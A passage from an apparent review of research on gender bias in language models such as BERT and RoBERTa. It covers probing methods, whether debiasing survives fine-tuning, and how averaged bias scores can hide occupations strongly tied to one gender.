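The probe could no longer do better than guessing, while the other two scores hardly changed. Gonen and Goldberg's result therefore seems to hold for BERT, at least for this linear method. Levy and colleagues attribute the difference between the probe and the other scores to gender that the vectors encode non-linearly. The correlation may also have stayed high for a simpler reason. "Captain" has a separate vector for each sentence it appears in, and these vectors probably lie close together. If the test counted them as one another's neighbours, the correlation would stay high even if the gender information were removed.

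*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) compared three debiasing methods with a different probe. It trained a classifier on words that state a gender, such as "he" and "mother", and tested it on stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "engineer", in sentences without gendered words. After ideal debiasing, the classifier would be right half the time. The classifier's confidence is the average distance of its predicted probability from 0.5.

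| Version | BERT-large, accuracy | confidence | ALBERT-large, accuracy | confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Context-Debias | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| CDA | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

SentenceDebias left the classifier with very low confidence in its predictions but almost the same accuracy as before. It shrank the gender signal without removing it, and a classifier trained on the debiased vectors could give the remaining signal more weight. Context-Debias removed the most gender information, but the fall in its SEAT effect size on BERT from 1.68 to 0.26 would suggest that much less remained than the probe detected. The list of male stereotypes was longer than the female one, so a classifier that always predicted "male" might score above 0.5. This makes the three figures near 0.6 hard to interpret.

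### Minimum description length probing

A probe can be accurate without revealing much about the representations, because with hundreds of numbers per vector and enough examples, a classifier can learn almost any labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports that a probe on ELMo representations identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with 97.5 percent accuracy. When each word instead had a randomly chosen part of speech, a probe still reached 91.9 percent.

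Their method measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Imagine that Alice has a set of vectors and their gender labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible:

1. She sends the first block of labels without compression, at one bit per label for two genders.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same classifier on that block.
3. Alice uses the classifier's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
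4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

For n labels with K possible values, the compression is

compression = n × log₂ K ÷ total number of bits sent

A compression of 1 means the vectors don't help, and higher values mean gender is easier to read from them. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and the first 100 take 100 bits. If the classifier learns quickly and the other 900 take 0.1 bits each, the total is 190 bits and the compression is 5.3. If it learns slowly and those 900 take 0.5 bits each, the total is 550 bits and the compression is 1.8. Both classifiers might end with the same accuracy. In the parts-of-speech example, the real labels took 96,000 bits and the random ones 515,000, a much clearer difference than the one in accuracy.

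### When debiasing changes only the classifier

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) used this probe to check whether models that look fair on a task have lost gender information internally. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks and debiased the training examples for each, but not the pretrained model.

The first task was to predict people's occupations from almost 400,000 biographies. Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". Subsampling drops biographies until each occupation has as many women as men, and oversampling repeats biographies of whichever gender has fewer. After fine-tuning, Orgad and colleagues froze the network and trained a new output layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. If debiasing had removed gender from the representations, the new layer would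 have had little gender information to use.

In the table, bias is the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the classifier recognises women than men in that occupation. Zero means no relation between the two.

| Training biographies | Gender compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
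| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling reduced bias by far the most, but retraining brought most of it back. Even before retraining, the compression score showed that gender was almost as easy to read as in the original model. Scrubbing made gender harder to read but hardly reduced this kind of bias. It worked better on a measure of whether a predicted occupation is equally reliable for women and men, where zero is ideal. Scrubbing lowered that score from 9.5 to 4.9, and retraining raised it only to 5.2. Subsampling lowered it to 1.2, but it rose to 8.4 after retraining.

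After scrubbing, a probe still identified the person's gender 68.8 percent of the time, down from 90.7 percent. Words such as "children" and "families" indicated women, and "software" and "theory" indicated men. Among nurses alone, "midwife" indicated women and "emergency" indicated men. A vector that accurately describes someone's work and life can therefore reveal their gender.

The second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues hid the pronouns and probed the vectors of profession words for each profession's stereotypical gender. The original model scored 6.6 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. Adding gender-swapped training examples cut the difference to 2.3 points, but it rose to 3.7 after retraining. Compression had fallen from 1.98 to 1.50, so in this case debiasing had changed the representations as well as the classifier.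 Removing names from the training text did not help on its own, since the difference was 7.3 points before retraining and 7.4 after.

Compression accounted for 82 percent of the variation in that difference between models (R² = 0.82) and 71 percent after retraining. For occupations, it accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in the bias shown in the table, rising to 30 percent after retraining. The highest figure on any occupation measure was 57 percent. For another model, DeBERTa, no figure exceeded 25 percent. CEAT, an association test similar to SEAT, accounted for less of the variation than compression did, at most 8 percent on occupations for RoBERTa and 15 percent for DeBERTa.

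Orgad and colleagues trained many copies of each model, but every copy belongs to one of four training conditions, so these correlations largely compare four groups and are less informative than they look. They support using compression as a warning sign, but they can't establish that gender information that can be read from the representations causes the bias.

### Gender from layer to layer

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) applied the same kind of probe to every layer of several encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa. They again used biographies labelled by gender, and compared each layer with the same layer in a network with random weights. Gender became harder to read through the middle layers, until it was less readable than in the random network. It then became much easier to read, with a sharp rise to a peak in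 the final layer, which classifiers normally use.

Debiasing could make a model's predictions much more neutral without changing this final layer much. The table's neutrality score comes from DiFair's sentences that state no gender, and 100 is ideal.

| BERT-large | Neutrality score | Gender compression, final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 23.08 |
| CDA throughout pretraining | 84.3 | 11.98 |
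| CDA added after pretraining | 84.6 | 20.34 |

The two CDA models look almost identical when judged by their predictions, but gender is far easier to extract from the second model's representations. Extra dropout had a similar effect on the smaller BERT, improving its neutrality score from 63.9 to 68.6 while slightly raising compression from 23.47 to 24.63. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that debiasing needs to happen during pretraining. CDA throughout pretraining does look better here, but the evidence comes from only one model trained that way.

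It is also unclear how much of this information reflects stereotypes. Compression above 20 suggests that most of the biographies state the person's gender openly, for example with a pronoun. A good model should represent stated gender, so an unbiased BERT could score high on this test too.

### Whether readable gender amounts to bias

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a layer as biased if gender is significantly easier to extract from it than from the random network. This definition would count a layer as biased for encoding the fact that "his wife" refers to a woman. Veloso and Schütze found that factual gender and stereotypes are entangled in individual units and larger circuits, so it may be hard to measure one without the other.

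Some probes find something that looks more like stereotyping. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and found a direction that separates male from female words. They checked where occupations fall along it in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The occupation's vector matched the gender stated in the sentence far more often when the pairing was stereotypical. The pronoun often did not override the association between plumbers and men, and this is hard to defend as factual knowledge.

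*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) makes the theoretical case for worrying about gender information that can be recovered from representations. It proves that, in its setting, a classifier whose internal representation contains no information about gender meets three common definitions of fairness. One of them, demographic parity, requires the classifier to give each label to women and men at the same rate. The proof doesn't show that a classifier with access to gender information is unfair, since the classifier may ignore that information.

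Orgad and colleagues left the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged, with a gender compression of 10.1, and trained only an output layer on its vectors, once with the original biographies and once with subsampled ones. The bias correlation was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 with the subsampled ones, while accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4 to 83.1 percent. Gender was equally readable in both systems because they used the same vectors. A probe therefore shows that a classifier could use gender, but finding out whether it does requires examining the classifier itself. Another classifier trained on the same vectors with ordinary data could still be biased.

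*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the vectors and checking whether the model's behavior changes. In BERT, how well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2, after removing the attention heads most important for each property.

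This kind of test suggests that models do use gender information. *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020) describes systems that predict emotion in tweets from BERT's vectors. Removing gender directions from the vectors layer by layer reduced the gender bias in the systems' predictions.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a model that behaves the same after an edit meant to remove gender information may still be using gender. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an attempt to remove the labels that a model was supposed to predict, which hardly changed its accuracy on the task. The paper suggests that the vectors held the same information in several places and that the method removed too little of it.

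A good test for occupations would erase gender from a trained classifier's vectors, without retraining it, and then compare its decisions about women and men. It would need two controls. Erasing the same number of random directions would show whether any damage to the vectors has the same effect. Erasing information the task certainly requires would show whether the method removes enough.

The LEACE experiment on biographies comes close to this, though without both controls. The gap between women and men narrowed when the researchers kept the profession classifier fixed, so the classifier had evidently been using gender or something closely correlated with it. The gap widened again after they refitted the classifier, even though LEACE is designed to make gender undetectable by linear probes. Failure to detect gender with a linear probe is therefore not evidence that the system treats women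 and men equally.

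## What happens when a debiased model is fine-tuned for a task

Fine-tuning can undo debiasing, so a model that scores well on intrinsic bias measures may still treat women and men unequally when it classifies biographies or compares sentences. Several studies have measured bias in debiased models after fine-tuning.

### Three tests of a finished system

Most of the biography experiments described so far are based on Bias in Bios (De-Arteaga et al., 2019), a dataset of 397,340 English biographies from 28 occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues found the biographies by searching web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The classifier doesn't see the first sentence of each biography, because it states the occupation. Bias is measured as the gap in true positive rate between men and women. If a classifier recognises 75 percent of male surgeons and 60 percent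 of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 15 percentage points.

Webster and colleagues measured bias with STS-bias, a sentence similarity test. If a system rates the similarity of "A nurse is walking" to "A woman is walking" at 3.5, and to "A man is walking" at 3.1, the gap for nurses is 0.4. The bias score is the correlation between these gaps and the share of women in each profession, so it would stay the same if every gap shrank by half.

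NLI-bias uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man ate a bagel" or "The woman ate a bagel", so the right answer is "neutral" both times. The original measure is the share of neutral answers, ideally 100 percent. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) instead uses the difference between the shares for male and female sentences. A system that answers "neutral" for 80 percent of the male sentences and 70 percent of the female ones scores 10 points. This version can miss stereotypes, because a system that infers "man" from "accountant" as often as it infers "woman" from "nurse" would score zero.

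### Intrinsic scores and task bias in 28 models

Kaneko and colleagues started with seven models: four versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and one of ALBERT. They applied Context-Debias, CDA and extra dropout separately to each one, which made 28 models including the originals. They scored the models with the StereoSet rule, the CrowS-Pairs rule and AULA, and then ran the three task tests.

The debiasing methods generally lowered intrinsic bias scores. After fine-tuning, bias tended to fall on STS-bias but rise on Bias in Bios and NLI-bias. In one smaller BERT, Context-Debias lowered all three intrinsic bias scores but raised all three task bias scores.

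To check whether intrinsic scores predict task bias, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the models two at a time:

τ = (pairs that both measures rank the same way − pairs they rank in opposite ways) ÷ all pairs

The 28 models form 378 pairs. A correlation of 1 means that the same model scores as more biased on both measures in every pair, and 0 means that this happens in only half of the pairs. Each cell below gives the correlation before and after fine-tuning, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

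| Task test | StereoSet rule | CrowS-Pairs rule | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | −0.02, then 0.24 | −0.17, then −0.17 | −0.20, then 0.11 |
| STS-bias | 0.53\*, then 0.38\* | −0.08, then 0.12 | 0.24, then 0.13 |
| NLI-bias | 0.22, then 0.21 | 0.16, then 0.05 | 0.30\*, then 0.17 |

The StereoSet rule predicted STS-bias fairly well, matching it on about three quarters of the pairs before fine-tuning. No intrinsic score reliably predicted bias on the biographies. Only three of the nine correlations rose after fine-tuning, even though the models had by then absorbed some of the bias in the task data.

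The measures may still be related despite these results. With 28 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a modest relationship. The models are also variants of only seven originals. Even so, a developer could not use these intrinsic scores to choose the fairest model for sorting biographies.

### Relearning bias from texts and labels

Kaneko and colleagues describe two ways in which fine-tuning can bring bias back. The task's texts may contain stereotypes, for instance if "nurse" mostly appears near "she". The labels can also add a stereotype to harmless text. The sentences "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are unbiased, but a model trained to label the first as implying the second will learn that nurses are women.

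Male words outnumbered female ones by 1.6 to 1 in the similarity training data, 1.7 to 1 in the biographies and 2.5 to 1 in the inference data. The number of models that became more biased increased in the same order, but so did the size of the training sets, which had 5,700, 251,000 and 392,700 examples. The amount of training could therefore explain the pattern as well as the gender imbalance does.

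They did not measure bias in the labels, which probably matters more here than bias in the texts. Their explanation of how the texts affect the model assumes that it keeps learning to fill in blanks, but in these experiments it learned only to predict labels. The texts could affect it only in combination with the labels, for example if biographies containing "she" were more often labeled "nurse".

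They also measured task bias every 500 steps while fine-tuning a smaller BERT and the larger RoBERTa. It rose on all three tasks in both the original and debiased models. Some of this rise would happen even if the models relearned no bias, because the new output layer starts with random weights and recognises hardly anyone's occupation, which leaves little room for a gap between women and men. Some debiased versions were more biased than the original model even early in fine-tuning, which is more telling than the rise.

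*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports the more hopeful result that debiasing can carry over to later tasks, including occupation prediction and pronoun resolution. Kaneko and colleagues object that this work covered only one masked model and two data sets on gender stereotypes. The earlier study also used a different procedure. It fine-tuned the model on one task with an added debiasing objective, then gave it a new output layer and fine-tuned it again on another task. Debiasing may last better if the model learns it while training on a task similar to the later one, though neither study tests this directly.

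### Static vectors that stay fixed

If relearning in the language model were the only problem, intrinsic scores should predict task bias much better when the task cannot change the vectors. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) studied this case using static word vectors from the programs word2vec and fastText. The vectors stayed fixed while systems were trained to resolve pronouns in English and detect hate speech in English and Spanish.

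They made some word vectors less biased and others more biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors closer together or further apart after training. For each version, they compared the score on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which SEAT extends to sentences, with the finished system's gaps between groups in recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct).

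A study of hundreds of models found no relationship between bias in the word vectors and bias in the task that held for all tasks and languages. In pronoun resolution, the two had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. FastText builds each word's vector partly from fragments shared with other words, so changing one word's associations has less predictable effects. In English hate speech detection, bias in the vectors correlated positively with the recall gap when the researchers adjusted the finished vectors, and negatively when they changed the training text.

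These results cannot come from bias relearned in the vectors, because the vectors did not change. The layers above them could still learn bias from the task data. The positive result was on pronoun resolution, the task most like the intrinsic test because both used common career words.

### How much bias comes from the task data

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of pretraining and task data in RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it on a version of Bias in Bios without pronouns and on Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They repeated this after applying SentenceDebias, after adding random noise to the word vectors, and with a network that had no pretraining.

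SentenceDebias reduced RoBERTa's association between pronouns and occupations, but the fine-tuned classifier's bias hardly changed. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Even with the correction set to 50 times its usual strength, the gender gaps across the 28 occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original gaps.

The network without pretraining is even stronger evidence, because it had learned no stereotypes before it saw the biographies, yet its gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary RoBERTa. Its accuracy was lower, at 80.4 percent instead of 86.3. The correlation would be just as high if all the gaps had shrunk by the same proportion, but Steed and colleagues report that their overall distribution also changed very little. The biographies alone are evidently enough to produce most of this bias.

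The pretrained model's pronoun associations correlated moderately (0.43) with the classifier's gender gaps. Steed and colleagues used a regression to separate these associations from the share of women in each occupation's biographies as predictors of the gaps. A 10 percent increase in that share was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Reducing the model's pronoun association by as much as SentenceDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in that ratio.

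Pretraining mattered more in toxicity classification. The fine-tuned RoBERTa classified the one-word comment "gay" as toxic. Removing every mention of identity terms from the training comments left the pretrained model with much the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93 with the original), but the pattern disappeared in a network without pretraining. Some of the bias against the groups these terms refer to must therefore have come from pretraining.

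### Swapping gender in the task data

Tokpo and colleagues question part of this evidence. Steed and colleagues measured how well SentenceDebias worked by the model's pronoun probabilities, but the method may lower the measured bias by changing the vectors for "he" and "she" while leaving the stereotype in "nurse". If so, there was less debiasing to transfer than it seemed. When Tokpo and colleagues reversed the test and had the model predict the stereotyped word from the gendered one, SentenceDebias still had the best score, so the objection may not matter much in practice.

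They fine-tuned the larger BERT and ALBERT models on biographies from 14 professions, seven with the highest shares of women and seven with the highest shares of men. They used the original biographies, then a set with a male and a female version of each biography, both with the same label. The table gives BERT's results in percentage points. "Effect of a swap" is the average change in the predicted probability when the gendered words in a test biography are swapped.

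| BERT version | Gap, original data | Gap, both versions | Effect of a swap, original data | Effect of a swap, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 12.2 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Context-Debias | 14.0 | 12.2 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| CDA | 13.2 | 11.6 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| SentenceDebias | 13.2 | 12.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

None of the debiasing methods changed the gap by more than half a point on the original data, far less than the error margins of 2 to 3 points. Adding the swapped biographies lowered the gap by 1.1 to 2.8 points in all eight combinations of model and method. The individual drops are small compared with the error margins, but their consistency suggests a real, modest benefit.

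After SentenceDebias, swapping pronouns and names had almost no effect on the classifier's predictions, but the gap between women and men did not narrow. This can happen because women's and men's biographies also differ in ways the swaps don't change, such as the specialties and interests they mention. For example, a classifier that doesn't rely on the word "she" can still fail to identify female surgeons because their biographies are less typical of the surgeons in its training data.

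The studies disagree about how much changing the task data helps. Steed and colleagues found almost no benefit from balancing the number of women and men in each occupation. In the retraining experiment described in the previous section, Orgad and colleagues found a large benefit on one measure before they retrained the output layer. This may be because Steed and colleagues had already removed the pronouns, so their classifier had to rely on subtler differences in how biographies describe women and men, which balancing the numbers does not change.

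### Whether mismatched tests explain the weak correlations

*Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) argues that intrinsic and extrinsic scores also disagree because researchers often measure them on different texts. The associations a model shows in short invented sentences may have little to do with those it uses to process biographies.

They tested this with Orgad and colleagues' occupation classifiers. In the original study, gender compression in the biographies accounted for 57 percent of the variation between models in one measure of task bias. When they measured compression in WinoBias sentences instead, the figure fell to 2.5 percent. The change of text caused the drop, since the models, the probe and the task measure were the same.

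This weakens the conclusion that intrinsic and extrinsic bias are unrelated. Kaneko and colleagues compared scores from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs with scores from quite different texts, and the clearest correlation in Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' study came from two tests about careers. But even with matched texts, no measure scored above 57 percent on this task. Matching the texts also would not explain why a RoBERTa model without pretraining developed the same gaps as a pretrained one.

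The extrinsic measures depend on their test data too. Orgad and Belinkov compared the original biographies with a test set balanced by gender within each occupation. The correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the gap in true positive rates only fell from 0.78 to 0.75. The correlation with the precision gap went from 0.71 to −0.89, which reverses the apparent direction of the bias.

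The gap in precision between genders depends on the gender mix of the test set, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier finds all 90 female and all 10 male nurses in a test set, but also mislabels five women and five men as nurses. Its precision is 95 percent for women and 67 percent for men. If the test set had 50 nurses of each gender, the same classifier with the same errors would have a precision of 91 percent for both.

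Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers, mostly on debiasing methods, and found that a third reported only intrinsic measures. They recommend testing the finished system with several measures and a balanced test set rather than relying on intrinsic scores.

### CDA and dropout in toxicity models

Jeoung and Diesner (2022) report in *What Changed?* that the effects of CDA and dropout persist after fine-tuning, at least on CrowS-Pairs. They debiased the smaller BERT and GPT-2, then fine-tuned them on Jigsaw (comments labelled for toxicity) and RtGender (online posts and replies labelled with the poster's gender). The table shows BERT's results. Each SEAT figure is the average absolute value of the test's six effect sizes.

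| BERT version | CrowS-Pairs (target 50): before | after Jigsaw | after RtGender | SEAT (target 0): before | after Jigsaw | after RtGender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3 | 51.9 | 56.1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| CDA | 55.3 | 42.4 | 47.7 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.06 |
| Dropout | 55.7 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Jeoung and Diesner treat a lower CrowS-Pairs score as better, but the target is 50. After fine-tuning on Jigsaw, the CDA model scored 7.6 points below 50, slightly further from it than the original BERT was before fine-tuning. Dropout moved the score past 50 after fine-tuning on RtGender. Jeoung and Diesner acknowledge that the SEAT results don't show a lasting benefit either. After fine-tuning on RtGender, the CDA model's average effect size was more than six times that of the model without debiasing.

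They also used causal mediation analysis, which changes an input and traces which parts of the network carry the effect to the output. The analysis appears to cover only GPT-2. It starts with a prompt such as "The engineer said that" and measures

y = P(she) ÷ P(he)

It then replaces "engineer" with "woman". For professions stereotyped as female, the replacement is a male word and the ratio is the other way up. The total effect is the proportional change:

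total effect = (y with the gendered word − y with the profession) ÷ y with the profession

To find one neuron's contribution, called its indirect effect, the program keeps the original prompt but gives that neuron the value it would have with the gendered word. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were concentrated in the first two layers, including the word vectors.

The average total effect was 2.87 in the original GPT-2, 2.05 after CDA and 1.86 after dropout. After fine-tuning on Jigsaw, it was about 0.1, with or without debiasing. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that fine-tuning may act as another stage of debiasing. A less favorable explanation is that the model lost information about factual gender. An effect of 0.1 means replacing "engineer" with "woman" raises the ratio of "she" to "he" by only about 10 percent, although "woman" should make "she" much more likely.

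These tests also cannot show whether the toxicity classifiers treated comments about women and men equally. The study reports the classifiers' accuracy, but it measures bias only from the language models' predictions and vectors.

### Whether newer methods last

None of the 2025 and 2026 methods described earlier has clearly shown a gain that lasts through fine-tuning on several tasks. Context-CDA comes closest. Parihar and colleagues debiased BERT with it, fine-tuned the model for each task and measured the bias again. Context-CDA did better than ordinary CDA on STS-bias, but only about as well on NLI-bias and Bias in Bios. STS-bias has by far the smallest training set of the three, and Kaneko and colleagues found that debiasing held up best on it. Context-CDA's advantage may therefore depend on how little fine-tuning changes the model.

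RobustDebias is meant to reduce bias during further training at filling in blanks, which Gandhi and colleagues call fine-tuning. A developer would still have to train the model on biographies or another task, so the method is less relevant here than its description suggests. HEIMAT's nearly unchanged GLUE average is not evidence that a reduction in bias lasts, because GLUE does not compare results for women and men.

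## How an average can hide an occupation closed to one gender

Most of the scores in the preceding sections summarise many words, sentences or occupations in one number. Someone who uses a model to sort job applications may care more about individual occupations. If the model never prefers "she" for an electrician in any tested sentence, that occupation is closed to women on that test, even if the model's average score is good.

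### Opposite gaps cancel

Suppose a model always fills the blank in "___ is a nurse" and similar sentences with either "he" or "she":

| Occupation (invented figures) | P(she) | Pronoun gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| Secretary | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| Electrician | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Roofer | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **0** |

A model that gave both pronouns equal probability for every job would have the same averages. The usual remedy is to drop the minus signs before averaging. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes the generative model Gopher, reports the average absolute value for this reason.

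Subtracting one occupation group's score from another's can also cancel a lean toward one gender that both groups share. de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, therefore measure two kinds of bias on WinoBias sentences. Stereotype is how much better a model predicts pronouns that fit an occupation's gender stereotype than pronouns that contradict it. Skew is how much better it predicts one gender's pronouns than the other's. A model that always chooses "he" has a very large skew but no stereotype.

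Something close to this happened when they fine-tuned BERT on gender-swapped text. By their formulas, stereotype fell from 17.3 to 0.1, while skew rose from 43.8 to 49.8. Their table swaps the two columns for the fine-tuned models, so the paper reports that skew almost disappeared. The model had stopped distinguishing between typically male and typically female jobs, but it still strongly favoured "he". The stereotype score of 0.1 does not show that the model chose a female pronoun for guards in only one sentence, in which a clerk works harder than the guard.

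### Large gaps among many small ones

Absolute values prevent cancellation, but a few large gaps can still disappear in the average. Take two invented models, each tested on 20 occupations. The first has no gap for 18 of them and a gap of 0.98 for the other two:

average = (18 × 0 + 2 × 0.98) ÷ 20 = 0.098

The second model has a gap of 0.098 for every occupation, so its average gap is the same as the first model's. If the two pronouns share all the probability, the second model gives the likelier pronoun 55 percent in every occupation, a mild lean, while the first gives one pronoun 99 percent in two occupations.

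With n occupations, the largest gap can be up to n times the average. Hossain and colleagues' MALoR score of 0.08 for the retrained BERT, an average over 60 occupations, could come from 59 balanced occupations and one in which one pronoun is 28 times as likely as the other. This is unlikely, because in most of the occupations they report separately, the two pronouns ended up about equally likely.

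Summing the gaps has the same weakness as averaging them. Orgad and Belinkov add up the absolute gaps in true positive rate over the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios and get 2.35 for a RoBERTa classifier. That total could come from a gap of about 8 percentage points in every occupation, or from gaps of about 78 points in three occupations and none in the rest.

For image generation, *DebFilter* (2026) reports a bias score for each of 60 occupations before and after debiasing, where lower is better. Pilots, mechanics and builders were among the occupations that started between 0.98 and 1. Most of the scores in that range fell sharply, often to near zero, but janitors, laborers and geologists still scored between 0.87 and 0.88 after debiasing. If the other 57 occupations had scored exactly zero, the average across all 60 would have been 0.04.

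### Counting preferences without their size

Stereotype scores ignore the size of each preference, as Liu's four-pair example showed. Suppose a model gives the stereotypical pronoun a probability of 98 percent in five occupations, and gives the other pronoun 51 percent in five more. It gets a perfect stereotype score of 50, although the first five occupations are almost closed to one gender and the other five are split almost evenly.

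Liu found a milder version of this imbalance in real models. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT's average margin was 21 percent larger in the pairs where it preferred the stereotypical sentence than in the others. The difference was 27 percent for RoBERTa and 12 percent for ALBERT.

A count can also hide a difference in the strength of a bias. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) applied Kurita's template score to "___ worked as a/an ___", with an occupation in the second blank. The share of occupations with a stereotypical lean was the same for both sizes of RoBERTa, but the average lean was stronger in the larger one. A count can overstate weak biases too. In *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (2020), counting wins and losses made most models look about equally biased, although the margins were small for most of the biases.

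De Vassimon Manela and colleagues note that their method counts a probability of 0.99 and one of 0.51 as the same choice. They left out sentences where the probabilities for the two genders differed by less than 0.1, and found that most of the model's choices were confident. Leaving these sentences out makes the counts more meaningful, but it removes the cases in which a model treats the genders almost equally.

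### Sixty professions before and after retraining

Bartl and colleagues provide one of the more detailed breakdowns by profession. Their association score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a person word's probability with the profession visible and its probability with the profession hidden. This is one of the two terms in Kurita's template score, applied to words such as "mother" or "son" instead of pronouns. They used five sentence templates, nine female and nine male person words, and the 60 professions from the first section. Women hold 88 to 99 percent of the jobs in the female group, 1 to 3 percent in the male group and 49 to 53 percent in the balanced group.

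The researchers then trained BERT for three passes over GAP, a set of 4,454 Wikipedia passages with ambiguous pronouns. They used only versions of the passages in which they had swapped the gendered words and first names. The last two columns below show the female association minus the male one, so zero means that naming the profession affects both equally.

| Professions | Female words, before | after | Male words, before | after | Gap, before | after |
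|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | −0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | −0.99 | −0.08 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.40 | 0.13 |
| Female | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.68 | −0.14 | 1.18 | 0.50 |

The training nearly closed the gap for male professions. For balanced professions, it overshot, turning a male lean into a smaller female one. For female professions, more than 40 percent of the gap remained. Naming one of these jobs still raised the odds of a female word over a male one by a factor of about 1.6, down from 3.3.

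Because the three groups are the same size, the average gap over all 60 professions is the average of the three group gaps, which was −0.07 before training and 0.18 after it. Judged by this average alone, BERT would seem to have started almost unbiased and become more biased, although the gap shrank in every group. If the minus signs are dropped before averaging, the average falls from 0.86 to 0.24. This correctly reflects the improvement, but not the fact that most of the remaining gap is in women's jobs.

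Associations also vary widely within the groups. Before training, housekeepers, nurses, receptionists and secretaries had very strong gender associations, and naming these jobs still made male words less likely after training. Paralegals, billing clerks, speech-language pathologists and dental hygienists had weak associations with both genders. These differences don't match the share of women in each job, since women hold 96 percent of dental hygienist jobs but 89 percent of housekeeping jobs. BERT seems to have learned which jobs people write about as women's work, or perhaps its training data included too little text about dental hygienists for it to learn much about them.

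For nearly every male profession, naming the job made female words less likely before training and more likely afterwards. The exception was "taper", someone who finishes drywall, probably because the word usually means "to become narrower". Crossing guards, lifeguards and medical scientists leaned male before training, even though about half of the people in these jobs are women. For very specific titles, such as "director of religious activities", even male words became less likely, which Bartl and colleagues attribute to the titles being rare.

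Female words changed much more than male ones in the male and balanced groups. Bartl and colleagues suggest that male words have a more stable position in BERT, or that the swapped text contained slightly more female names and pronouns than male ones. The second explanation would also account for the overshoot. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the original passages, which were already balanced by gender, so the choice of text may have contributed as much to the improvement as the swapping did.

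As with Kurita's score, equal associations don't mean equal probabilities, so an occupation could remain closed to women in BERT's predictions even where this table shows almost no gap.

### Why the measure failed in German

Bartl and colleagues also applied the score to a German BERT, with very different results:

| Professions | Female words | Male words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 2.14 | 1.46 | 0.68 |
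| Balanced | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.78 |
| Female | 2.05 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Naming any profession made both male and female words much more likely, and the profession's group hardly mattered. This is because German, like Maltese, usually marks the worker's gender in the job title. A female firefighter is a "Feuerwehrfrau" and a male one is a "Feuerwehrmann", and the test sentences always used the form that matched the person. The model can therefore use "Feuerwehrfrau" to predict that the hidden word is "Mutter" (mother) and not "Vater" (father), so the score mainly measured the factual gender marked by the job title. Female words probably scored higher because the feminine ending marks gender more clearly than the masculine form, which is also the default.

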